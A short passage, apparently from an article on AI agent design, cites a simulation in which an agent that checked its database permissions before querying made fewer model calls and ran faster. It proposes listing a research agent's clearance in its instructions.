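Telling the agent what it may access is still useful. Klisura and colleagues simulated an agent that handled 2,000 database requests and could retry each one up to three times. The agent made 5,168 model calls and took 4.4 seconds per request on average when it tried queries without considering permissions, compared with 2,734 calls and 0.5 seconds when it checked permissions first. The research agent's instructions could likewise list its effective clearance, so that it doesn't waste time requesting adapters that the loader will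 reject.
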